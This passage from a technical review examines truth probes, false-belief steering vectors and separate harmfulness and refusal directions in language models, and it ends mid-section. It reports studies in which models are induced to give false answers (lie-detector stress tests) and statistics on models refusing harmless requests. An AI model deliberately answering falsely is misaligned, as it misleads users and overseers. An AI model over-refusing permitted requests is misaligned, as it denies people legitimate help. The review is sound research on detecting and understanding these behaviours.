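In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.3 70B more likely to give a false answer than the true one by showing it a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, with examples that followed the rule. Two probes trained on plain true and false statements still separated true answers from false ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 1.00. A probe trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest scored 0.40, slightly worse than chance. So some directions from supplied statements follow truth even when the model currently prefers a false answer, at least in a large fine-tuned model.

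The same two probes failed when the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it, scoring 0.07 and 0.11. Von Klinski and colleagues corrected this by adding training questions on which the system prompt required the wrong answer. The model assigned that answer more than 99% of the probability, but the researchers still labelled it false. The new probe scored 1.00 on both tests, and 0.98 on statements the model generated while playing characters such as a flat-earther. This suggests that a probe can still read the model's ordinary judgement of the facts when the model's output contradicts it.

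Whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's answer also depends on the layer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. They trained probes on the Alice prompts, where the truth and the model's answer agree, and tested them on the Bob prompts. Probes on the middle layers usually still indicated the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong answer.

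Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found a similar split in a game where models tell a secret bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. With Gemma-2-9B, a truth probe trained on the ally's prompts scored 0.006 on the rival's prompts at the final layer, an almost complete reversal, but 1.00 at some earlier layers. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt also scored 1.00 at the final layer, so the truth was still recoverable from the activations there. However, the prompt stated the secret bit, so the second probe may only have detected a copy of it.

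A probe's score for an answer can also rise just because the model repeats it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a correctness probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and applied it unchanged to later turns. When the user only asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the score rose on 79 of 80 questions. It also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. Being asked again is no evidence for a wrong answer, so this looks more like attachment to an answer than a considered belief. But the pattern did not hold on new questions in four of the other models Tran tested.

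In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence that correctness directions don't just track what a model would write. They trained probes mostly on pairs of a correct and a wrong answer that the model had itself produced, so the correct answer usually had the higher probability, as in agreement pairs. Yet for 9% of test questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.47 and "BMW" at 0.02.

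A probe that had learned only how likely the model was to write each answer could not have done this. But when Gekhman and colleagues showed Gemma each answer and asked whether it was correct, Gemma rated "Volvo Buses" slightly above "BMW" (0.98 against 0.94). The masses in the multiple-choice experiments also come from a model that can see the answers, so they may be closer to this kind of judgement than to what the model would write unaided. This makes the belief reading more plausible for those experiments than the word "preference" suggests.

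## False beliefs, where answer pairs and story pairs give different directions

A model can also track what a character in a story believes, which may differ from what the model itself treats as true. Researchers test this with the false-belief task. A character sees where an object is and leaves, someone moves the object, and the model has to say where the character will look for it. The right answer is the old place, because the character still believes the object is there. Psychologists devised the task to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) recounts that every three-year-old tested on an early version in the 1980s failed, while 86% of children between six and nine passed.

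In the true-belief version, the character watches the move, so the right answer is the new place. Anyone who always names the old place gets every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong. Both versions are needed to tell whether an answer depends on what the character saw.

Two studies built steering directions for the false-belief task from different kinds of pairs. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2026) kept the story fixed and changed the answer. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) also used pairs that kept the answer fixed and changed the story. Comparing the studies can show what a direction built from each kind of pair can pick up, but not which kind steers better, because they used different models, steered different parts of them and measured different things.

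### Right and wrong answers to the same story

Chulo and Joshi took their stories from BigToM, a benchmark introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues made it by having GPT-4 fill in the details of a shared plot. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor believes the pitcher contains almond milk if she sees the swap, and still believes it contains oat milk if she doesn't.

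Chulo and Joshi assembled 752 triplets, each made up of a story with a question, a correct answer and an incorrect answer. Half the triplets used false-belief stories and half true-belief stories. To steer Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, they built vectors for layers 14 to 30 from the differences between the correct and incorrect answers. They then tested the model on 1,000 false-belief stories, each with two lettered options in random order. Steering raised its accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%.

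Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, and the wrong answer usually had the larger answer mass in these stories. The order of the options was random, so a preference for one letter would also have given about 50%. The unsteered model must therefore have favoured the wrong answer for its content, usually naming what was really in the pitcher. Steering weakened this tendency but did not remove it.

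Steering corrected 217 answers, but the number of correct answers rose by only 142, from 325 to 467, so it must also have made 75 correct answers wrong. It changed 32% of the answers that had been wrong and 23% of those that had been right. If steering had reversed answers at random, the two rates should have been about equal. The difference suggests that steering pushed the model towards correct answers but also caused a good deal of disruption. Chulo and Joshi don't report results for a random vector of the same length, which would have shown how much disruption to expect.

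They also don't explain how they obtained 1,000 false-belief stories from a benchmark with 200 basic stories, or whether they excluded the stories used to build the vectors. If the two sets overlapped, the gain might be smaller on new stories.

### A push towards the old answer

In every test story, the right answer was the original state, so a vector that made the model name the original milk more often, whatever Noor had seen, would have raised the score. It would lower the score on true-belief stories, but the reported evaluation doesn't include any.

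The balanced triplets offer some protection against this. Whether Noor saw the swap cancels, because both answers in a triplet follow the same story. Let $t$ be the vector for an answer that matches the character's belief, and $r$ the vector for naming the old state instead of the new one. If $b_i$ is +1 for a false-belief story and −1 for a true-belief story, the difference between the correct and incorrect answers is

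$$d_i = t + b_i\, r .$$

With equal numbers of each kind of story, $r$ cancels in the average and only $t$ remains. A plain difference of means should therefore do little to push the model towards the old answer, although it could still contain other confounds.

But Chulo and Joshi describe their vectors as using "PCA-centered activation differences" and give no formula. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for a main axis of variation, and a difference lies along the same axis as its reverse. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the average squared size of the differences along $u$ is

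$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (d_i \cdot u)^2 = (t \cdot u)^2 + (r \cdot u)^2 .$$

If $t$ and $r$ are perpendicular, the main axis is the longer of the two. Subtracting the average difference first would remove $t$ and leave only $r$. So depending on the procedure, even a perfectly balanced contrast set could have produced a vector for the old answer.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, show why results on both kinds of story matter. They followed each BigToM story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and labelled it both by whether the protagonist believed it and by whether it was true. They trained probes on these labels and steered two models with the probes' directions. One direction led away from "true". Another led towards "believed but false". The last column of the table gives the percentage of stories for which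 the model answered both versions correctly:

| Model and steering | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, away from "true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B, towards "believed but false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, towards "believed but false" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering Mistral away from "true" improved its false-belief score about as much as Chulo and Joshi improved Gemma's, and from nearly the same starting point. It also lowered Mistral's score on true-belief stories by 11 percentage points. If Gemma's true-belief score fell by a similar amount, its average over both kinds of story rose by less than two points.

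DeepSeek's false-belief score rose by 27 points, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose by only one point. The share with only the false-belief version right rose from 10% to 36%, as would happen if the direction pushed the model towards the old answer. Mistral's improvement with the same kind of direction was much more convincing. Its share of stories with both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, while random directions had almost no effect. In the earlier experiments that Chulo and Joshi extend, vectors from correct and incorrect answers also helped several Llama 2 models on both kinds of story. Gemma may have improved in the same way, but we can't tell from its false-belief score.

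A single word can create this kind of push. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared questions that end "X thinks the book is in the …" with questions that end "X goes to get the book from the …". With "thinks", the pre-trained 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered 94% of false-belief questions correctly but only 19% of true-belief questions. With "goes", it scored 54% and 90%. The researchers suggest that people often say "X thinks" when X may be mistaken, so the model has learned to expect the belief to be false.

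They then made a "think" vector for the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by subtracting activations for the "goes" questions from those for the matching "thinks" questions. For each test scenario, they built the vector from the other 11 scenarios. Adding it at layers 10 to 12 made the model better at false-belief questions with "goes" and worse at the corresponding true-belief questions. The pairs were well matched, but a researcher who tested only false beliefs could easily have called it a theory-of-mind vector.

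### The evidence for emotional processing

To find out what changed inside Gemma when its score rose, Chulo and Joshi trained a probe for each of 45 "cognitive actions", such as questioning an assumption or perceiving an emotion, using 31,500 short first-person narratives that Gemma had written. They then counted the layers, from 10 to 20, where each probe detected its action. With steering, the perception of emotion appeared in 1.73 more layers on average and questioning in 1.24 fewer. The abstract gives +2.23 and −0.78 for the same two actions, perhaps because they measured at three points in each question. They conclude that emotional understanding, not analytical reasoning, underlies the model's success.

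The probes can't support that conclusion, because steering can change their readings directly. If $w$ holds a probe's weights, its score after steering at the same layer is

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\, w \cdot v .$$

The added term depends only on how the steering vector aligns with the probe, so it is the same for every story. An emotion probe's score could therefore rise even if emotion had nothing to do with the answer. Later layers may add other changes, but the counts don't separate those from the direct effect.

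The averages also cover all 1,000 stories, most of which the model still got wrong. If emotional processing caused the corrections, it should have increased more in the 217 stories that steering corrected than in the 75 where it turned a right answer wrong. The researchers could get better evidence by removing the emotional component from the vector and checking whether accuracy still rises. Hiramatsu and colleagues did a similar test with the refusal component of their "unsafe" direction.

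### Changing the belief without changing the answer

The obvious story pair for false beliefs varies whether the character sees the change, and this also changes the right answer. Sahin and colleagues separated these two properties with three kinds of pair. They use "divergence" to mean a mismatch between a representation, such as a character's belief, and the present state of the world.

One of their stories is about a taco truck. Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and its owner, Bob, then moves it to Juniper Lane. Asked where Alice would go to find it, the model should answer Elm Avenue. If she had seen Bob move it, the answer would be Juniper Lane. Swapping the two streets gives the other stories they need:

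| What changes | One story | Other story | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Elm to Juniper, unseen | Juniper to Elm, seen | Elm, Elm |
| Answer | Elm to Juniper, unseen | Juniper to Elm, unseen | Elm, Juniper |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, unseen | Elm to Juniper, seen | Elm, Juniper |

They used these pairs to find the attention heads that mattered in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 of them. For each pair, they saved one head's output at the last token of one story and inserted it at the same place while the model processed the other. If $c$ is the answer they expected the insertion to favour, $y$ the correct answer, and $f$ and $f^{*}$ the logits before and after, the head's score is

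$$s = \left(f^{*}(c) - f^{*}(y)\right) - \left(f(c) - f(y)\right) .$$

Suppose they take a head's output from the unseen move and insert it into the story in which Alice watches the truck go from Juniper to Elm. If the head signals divergence, the model should now treat Alice's belief as out of date and lean towards Juniper. The head can't produce this shift by copying the first story's answer, because the right answer is Elm in both stories.

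The pairs that changed divergence mainly picked out heads in layers 29 to 35, while the pairs that changed the answer picked out heads in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.21. Their sum had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores from the pairs that changed both, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from another family, showed the same pattern.

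The ordinary minimal pair, in which one event is either seen or unseen, therefore combines two mechanisms in these models. Some heads detect that the belief is out of date, and later heads retrieve the place. A researcher who used only the last row of the table could not have distinguished the two mechanisms.

### Photographs and Python code

Sahin and colleagues then tested whether the divergence heads were specific to beliefs, using a comparison from psychology between false beliefs and outdated photographs. When Bob moves the truck, a photograph of it on Elm Avenue becomes outdated, just as Alice's belief does, but the photograph doesn't involve anyone's mind. Brain-imaging studies have also used this comparison, and they usually find that a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

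Their other comparison was a short Python program. The line `b = a.copy()` makes `b` a separate copy of the list `a`, so a later change to `a` doesn't affect `b`. The line `b = a` makes both names refer to the same list, so a change to `a` also appears in `b`. Asking for an element of the copy resembles asking what Alice believes, because the copy, like her outdated belief, doesn't reflect the later change.

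Mostly the same heads mattered in all three tasks. The heads' scores from pairs that changed divergence correlated at 0.87 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

The steering test is more direct. At 22 heads chosen from the belief stories, the researchers computed a difference of means between the two divergence conditions, separately for each task. They scaled each direction to suit the task they were testing, added it to the heads' outputs and measured the shift towards the wrong one of the two possible answers, beyond the effect of a random vector of the same length. On belief questions the shifts were:

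| Source of the direction | Shift on belief questions, in logits |
|---|---|
| Belief stories | +20.9 |
| Photograph stories | +23.2 |
| Python code | +15.6 |

The directions from photographs worked slightly better on beliefs than the directions from beliefs, even though the belief directions came from the test prompts themselves. Reversing the directions reversed the effect. Assigning the directions to the wrong heads gave shifts of less than one logit, so the effect depends on matching each direction to its head.

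Transfer was weaker elsewhere. On photograph questions, the directions from beliefs had 68% of the effect of the photographs' own directions, and those from code had 23%. On code questions, the figures were 36% for beliefs and 39% for photographs. The directions probably share a component but also contain parts specific to each kind of prompt, because if divergence were the same vector in every task, each direction should have worked equally well everywhere.

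Transfer of this kind tests whether a direction's name is accurate. The results on photographs and programs show that "false-belief direction" is too narrow a name. If Sahin and colleagues had used only the belief stories, the name would have seemed reasonable, because the pairs were carefully matched and the causal effect was large. Matching removed the answer as a confound, but every story was about a belief, so the pairs couldn't show whether the remaining variable was specific to beliefs.

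The researchers knew which prompts involved divergence and chose the sign for each one to push the model towards the wrong answer, so the large shifts don't mean that steering improved the model. In a separate experiment, they took the average for false-belief stories minus the average for true-belief stories and added this single fixed vector to the activations after layer 41. Accuracy on true-belief stories fell from 92.9% to 64.4%, compared with 85.8% for a random vector. In 31.1% of these stories, the model now gave the old location. The vector also reduced the average probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.63 on simple location questions that involved no beliefs.

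### What the shared variable could be

"Divergence" may not be quite the right name either, because the outdated answer is the place mentioned first in all of Sahin and colleagues' belief and photograph stories. A direction built from those stories could make the model choose the first place mentioned, much as a direction from contrastive activation addition could capture the answer letter instead of the behaviour.

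Sahin and colleagues used the programs for a partial check, varying the queried position in the list and adding unrelated lines before and after the code. The outputs of the divergence heads clustered much more by whether the program copied the list than by any of these positions. The heads still affected the answer when the researchers put the correct value at the same point in both programs of a pair.

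But in every program the old value still comes before the new one, so "use the earlier value" remains a possible description. One result counts against it. When a program changed one element of the list and the question asked about another, the heads' outputs still differed somewhat between the copy and the original, even though both gave the same answer.

Stories in which the false belief is newer than the truth would distinguish between the two descriptions. Suppose Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue, where it stays, and Bob then tells her that it has moved to Juniper Lane. Her belief is false, but the right answer to where she thinks the truck is would now be the place mentioned last.

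Experiments on stated beliefs avoid the problem of order. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue" and "In the painting, the cup is green", in random order. Other versions replaced the painting with someone's belief, the past or a hypothetical situation. The researchers looked for a small set of directions that controlled which colour the model gave when the part of the activation along them was swapped between prompts. In three model families, directions found with one kind of context also controlled the others, belief included, much more than random directions did. This is independent support for a variable broader than belief, although the models were smaller and the method did not add a fixed vector.

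The companion paper by the same researchers, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), adds a distinction similar to the one between divergence and answer. They gave models one sentence about what Anna believes and another about what is true. At the token that completed the answer, directions trained to control the believed colour controlled the real colour almost as well, so they encoded the colour but not whether it was believed or real. At the question, separate directions selected the belief or the reality. Removing the belief directions from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

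These results don't rule out computations that serve only beliefs. Sahin and colleagues say that other parts of the model may be specific to belief, and that their regular stories may not demand much reasoning about minds. One candidate is the step that infers a belief from what a character could see. Steele and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B, changing which of two people an observer had watched changed the observer's inferred belief in 99% of cases, but adding a sentence about visibility did not change beliefs that were stated directly. Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a signal that records who can see whom, which the model uses to update the observer's beliefs.

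Subtracting the shared component from a belief direction could reveal a part specific to belief. If the remainder still changed answers about Alice but no longer changed answers about photographs or copied lists, that would be some evidence for calling it a belief direction.

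## Harmfulness and refusal, where the two labels can be crossed

Sahin and colleagues could separate a character's belief from the right answer just by rewriting the story. Harmfulness and refusal are harder to separate because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. If a model always did this, sorting requests by harmfulness (a concept label) or by whether the model refused (an outcome label) would produce the same two groups.

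Models make mistakes in both directions, however. They answer some harmful requests, and they refuse some harmless ones that sound alarming, which researchers call over-refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) gives realistic proportions for a model that had just been through safety training. The test was XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless requests with sensitive wording and 200 harmful requests for contrast. The model refused 9.2% of the harmless requests and 76% of the harmful ones, which gives these four groups (the examples are invented):

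| Request | Example | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How do I get into my neighbour's email? | 152 | 48 |
| Harmless | How do I kill a frozen program? | 23 | 227 |

Harmful requests make up 87% of those the model refused and 17% of those it answered, a gap of 0.69. Sorting by harmfulness instead gives refusal a gap of 0.67. In the weighted sum from earlier, the two directions are

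$$v_{\text{by refusal}} = a_{\text{refusal}} + 0.69\, a_{\text{harm}}, \qquad v_{\text{by harm}} = a_{\text{harm}} + 0.67\, a_{\text{refusal}} .$$

If the harmfulness and refusal vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the directions built from the two labels have a cosine of 0.93, so the choice of label hardly matters. The two directions would be even closer with everyday harmless requests, which models seldom refuse.

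Researchers often name a direction after the outcome, refusal, even when they built it from prompts labeled by the concept, harmfulness. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes its "refusal direction" as the average activation on 450 harmful prompts minus the average on 450 harmless ones, following a method Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. Adding such a direction makes models refuse, but it might do so by making the request seem harmful.

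### Which label the mistakes follow

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used models' mistakes to find out which of the two labels their activations follow. They studied chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed tokens that close the user's turn in the chat format.

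Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the end of the instruction and at the end of the whole prompt. At each position, they located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the instruction, both kinds of mistake were closer to the cluster that matched the request's harmfulness. At the end of the whole prompt, both were closer to the cluster that matched the model's response. They conclude that the model represents harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second.

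The comparison shows which label has more influence at a position, but the other label may have an influence there too. Suppose harmfulness adds a vector $a$, refusal adds a vector $b$, and nothing else differs. The two clusters are centred on $a + b$ and $0$, and a harmful request that the model answered lies at $a$. Its distance is the length of $b$ from the harmful cluster's centre and the length of $a$ from the harmless cluster's centre. It is therefore closer to the harmful cluster whenever $a$ is longer than $b$, even if the two are nearly the same length.

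*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* itself raises another objection, that the model may misclassify some requests. If it classifies a harmful request as harmless and answers it, the activation at the end of the prompt could still represent the model's own classification of harmfulness. This explanation requires the model to classify the request correctly at the end of the instruction and change its classification a few tokens later, which is possible but less simple.

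The end of the instruction has its own confound, because the last word or punctuation mark varies between requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the instruction's final token explained where requests fell along a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. If one dataset's requests end in full stops and the other's don't, a direction built at that position could partly represent punctuation.

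### Asking about harm while steering

Zhao and colleagues then built a direction at each position. The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction is the average for refused prompts minus the average for accepted ones, taken at the end of the whole prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

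That low figure is weaker evidence for two separate concepts than it may seem, because the directions differ in token position as well as in label. Changing the label alone may barely change a direction, as the XSTest figures illustrate. Much of the difference could come from position, since a model may represent the same property differently at two tokens.

Steering with either direction made all three models refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate could not show whether the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a question that the two should affect in opposite ways. For example, they told the model that a user wants to make a cake and asked whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A vector that makes the request seem harmful should make "Certainly" more likely, while one that only promotes words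 of refusal should make "No" more likely.

Without steering, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a plainly harmful request, though, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The unchanged "No" in the first case therefore doesn't mean that the refusal direction has no effect on this question. Its effect was the opposite of making the request seem more harmful.

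The refusal direction may be closer to a preference for negative words than to a decision to decline. In the discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined it. One of the researchers replied that the name mainly describes what the vector does, and that without the forced choice the model would sometimes decline and sometimes answer with something like "No". Asking a question where "No" means harmful, like Dong and colleagues' reversed question, would show whether the vector favours the word "No" or a judgement of harmlessness.

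The separation doesn't seem limited to the original models. *HARC* (2026) rebuilds both directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, where they differ in some layers, and reports the same structure in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions differ most in the late layers. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. A single "harmfulness" direction may therefore depend on which harms the researcher included.

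### Three directions from four groups

A crossed design uses all four combinations of harmfulness and refusal and gives each the same weight. Let $\mu$ be a group's average activation, with $H$ for harmful, $S$ for harmless, $R$ for refused and $A$ for answered. The directions for the concept and the outcome are

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{HR} - \mu_{SR}) + (\mu_{HA} - \mu_{SA})\right],$$

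$$v_{\text{refusal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{HR} - \mu_{HA}) + (\mu_{SR} - \mu_{SA})\right].$$

Each difference in the first formula holds the response fixed, so refusal cancels, while each difference in the second holds harmfulness fixed. Both formulas use the same prompts and token position, so a researcher could compare the resulting directions without the position problem that affects the cosine of 0.1.

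The four groups also give a direction for success, if success means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones:

$$v_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{HR} + \mu_{SA}) - (\mu_{HA} + \mu_{SR})\right].$$

This is zero if harmfulness and refusal add, and can be nonzero only if they interact, for example through something the model computes when it detects a harmful request and acts on that detection.

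Without equal weights, a success direction would look quite different. In the XSTest example, the model responded correctly to 379 requests, of which 40% were harmful, and incorrectly to 71, of which 68% were harmful. It refused 40% of the first group and 32% of the second. The plain difference of means between successes and failures is

$$v = -0.28\, a_{\text{harm}} + 0.08\, a_{\text{refusal}} .$$

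The direction from the model's failures to its successes mostly points towards harmless requests, because the model made more of its mistakes on harmful ones. A researcher might mistakenly call this direction "appropriate caution".

Some groups in the crossed design are small. If activations vary equally in all four groups, the 23 harmless requests that the model refused account for 58% of the sampling variance in the estimate of either direction. Even unlimited examples in the other three groups would reduce the typical error by only about a quarter.

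Crossing the two labels can also leave a group empty. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how three models responded to XSTest. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused every unsafe request and 26% of the safe ones, so the group of harmful requests it answered is empty. Gemma-2-9B refused 78% of the unsafe requests and 83% of the safe ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to harmfulness.

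Grading errors matter most in the smallest group. If a grader mistook 2% of the 227 correct answers to harmless requests for refusals, the group of 23 real refusals would also contain four or five mislabeled answers.

The examples in the rare groups are also unusual. A model usually refuses a harmless request because of something in it, perhaps the word "kill", while the harmful requests it answers may be mild or politely worded. Refused requests would then contain more alarming words than answered ones at either level of harmfulness. Crossing the labels removes harmfulness from the refusal direction but not this difference in wording, just as matching arithmetic problems on difficulty leaves other differences between solved and failed ones.

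### Two constructions in one model

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) come closest to comparing the two constructions directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five kinds of language task, some with alarming content. Translating an alarming sentence or judging its sentiment is harmless, but the model sometimes refused. They collected 48 harmless requests that it refused, 157 harmless requests that it answered and 75 harmful requests that it refused.

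They subtracted the average for answered harmless requests from the average for refused harmless requests, and separately from the average for refused harmful requests. The first subtraction gave an outcome-labelled direction with harmfulness held fixed. In the second, both labels changed at once, as they mostly do in the usual recipe for a refusal direction. At layer 17, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41.

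If harmfulness and refusal add perpendicular vectors, a cosine of 0.41 means the harmfulness vector is about 2.2 times as long as the refusal vector. Alternatively, the model may refuse harmless requests differently from harmful ones, which is how Maskey and colleagues interpret the result. Harmful requests that the model answered would help decide between these explanations. If refusal always added the same vector, the difference between refused and answered requests should be the same for harmful requests as for harmless ones. In one of their tests the model refused only 68% of harmful requests, so answered ones should have been available.

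Task type is a confound in this comparison. All 48 harmless requests that the model refused came from sentiment analysis and translation, but only 64 of the 157 it answered did. If the researchers pooled the tasks, as their formula implies, the share of requests from these two tasks differs by 0.59 between the refused and answered groups. The model represents the task strongly, since a probe could identify it with 99% accuracy by layer 6. Within a single task, refused and answered requests lay closer together than in the pooled data.

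Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal has a different direction in each task. They had only 20 refusals in one task and 28 in the other, so noisy estimates of the same direction could also look different. But they found a similar pattern in a larger set of twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts, which makes noise a less likely explanation.

### A balanced test for steering

A crossed test set can show what steering with a direction does, even when the direction comes from an ordinary contrast set. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested eleven directions on 200 prompts, 50 in each of the four groups. They built each direction by comparing harmless prompts with one kind of prompt that a model should decline or may wrongly refuse, such as hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities or requests too incomplete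 to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6.

The unsteered model refuses exactly half the harmful prompts and half the harmless ones, because the researchers chose the prompts that way. With steering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused these percentages:

| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50 | 50 |
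| Hate speech | 100 | 100 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 92 | 90 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 88 | 85 |
| Incomplete requests | 65 | 70 |

Each of these vectors made the model refuse more harmful prompts, which on its own would suggest a safer model, but refusals of harmless prompts rose by about as much. The model therefore became no better at telling the two apart. Across all eleven directions and three models, the share of correct responses stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%.

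Many of these results come from steering so strong that the model refuses almost everything, where any two directions would look alike. The result for the direction built from incomplete requests is more informative, because the model still answered about a third of the prompts. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found broadly the same trade-off.

The wording of the refusals did vary. Directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while those from requests that treat the model as human made the model stress that it isn't human. The directions therefore all seem to push the model towards refusing, but to lead it to give different reasons.

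### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Son and colleagues studied what refusals share by varying the reason for them. A model may refuse because it can't know the answer or because giving the answer would be unsafe. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four matched questions, each with one question of each kind and an answerable version of both. One example asks how to find a phone number:

| Reason to refuse | Refusal question | Answerable version |
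|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | a character in a novel | the Library of Congress |
| Safety | a named resident of the user's building | the building's management office |

For each reason, they subtracted the activations for the answerable questions from those for the matching refusal questions, at the last token of the prompt. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, along with a version of each that they had fine-tuned on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. In two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72.

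If each direction is the sum of a shared refusal vector and a vector for its own reason for refusing, and these three vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two directions should be 0.5. To match the measured cosines, the shared vector would have to be 1.5 to 2 times as long as the others. Son and colleagues also report that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line halfway between them. This adds no evidence, because the projection is $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the directions, so even perpendicular directions would have a projection of 0.71.

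GPT-4o-mini was told to prefer public institutions and official sources when it wrote the answerable versions of both kinds of question. The shared direction may therefore represent the difference between a private or invented person and a public body, as well as refusal.

Son and colleagues checked whether similar wording explained the agreement by comparing the questions' activations. In Llama, the activations for the two answerable questions had a cosine of 0.94, and those for the two refusal questions 0.90. They reason that wording alone would not make the refusal questions less alike than the answerable ones. But a common preference for public institutions would also make the answerable questions more alike, so this check can't rule out such a preference. A separate set of 125 examples adapted from XSTest gave a cosine of 0.76 in Qwen3.5-9B, so the agreement is less likely to be an artefact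 of the original questions.

There is also direct evidence that refusal is part of what the two directions share. In the last layer of the further-trained Llama, the shared direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Steering with either direction made the further-trained models refuse more of the answerable questions, strongly in Llama but weakly in Gemma.

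A probe trained on the safety questions classified the knowledge questions with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on the knowledge questions reached only 58% to 63% on the safety questions. Son and colleagues take this to mean that safety refusals rely more on the shared part. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so the asymmetry must come from something else, such as how widely the activations spread or where each probe's threshold lies. A misplaced threshold can lower accuracy even when the direction is good. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would show whether that happened here.

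Varying the reason for refusal doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal within the safety questions. Son and colleagues started with 600 candidate pairs, and their last filter kept a set only if all six models refused both refusal questions and answered both answerable ones. In the final data, the models therefore refused every harmful question and answered every harmless version.

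## Matched pairs that are then filtered by outcome

Son and colleagues started with matched questions, then kept only the sets on which every model refused and answered as intended. Other researchers similarly write or generate pairs that differ in a concept, run the model on them, and discard the cases where it didn't do what they wanted. The concept and the intended outcome are then both present in every remaining positive example and both absent from every negative one.

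When one example in a pair fails the filter, the researcher can discard the whole pair or only that example, and this choice affects what the direction captures.

### Two filters on the arithmetic problems

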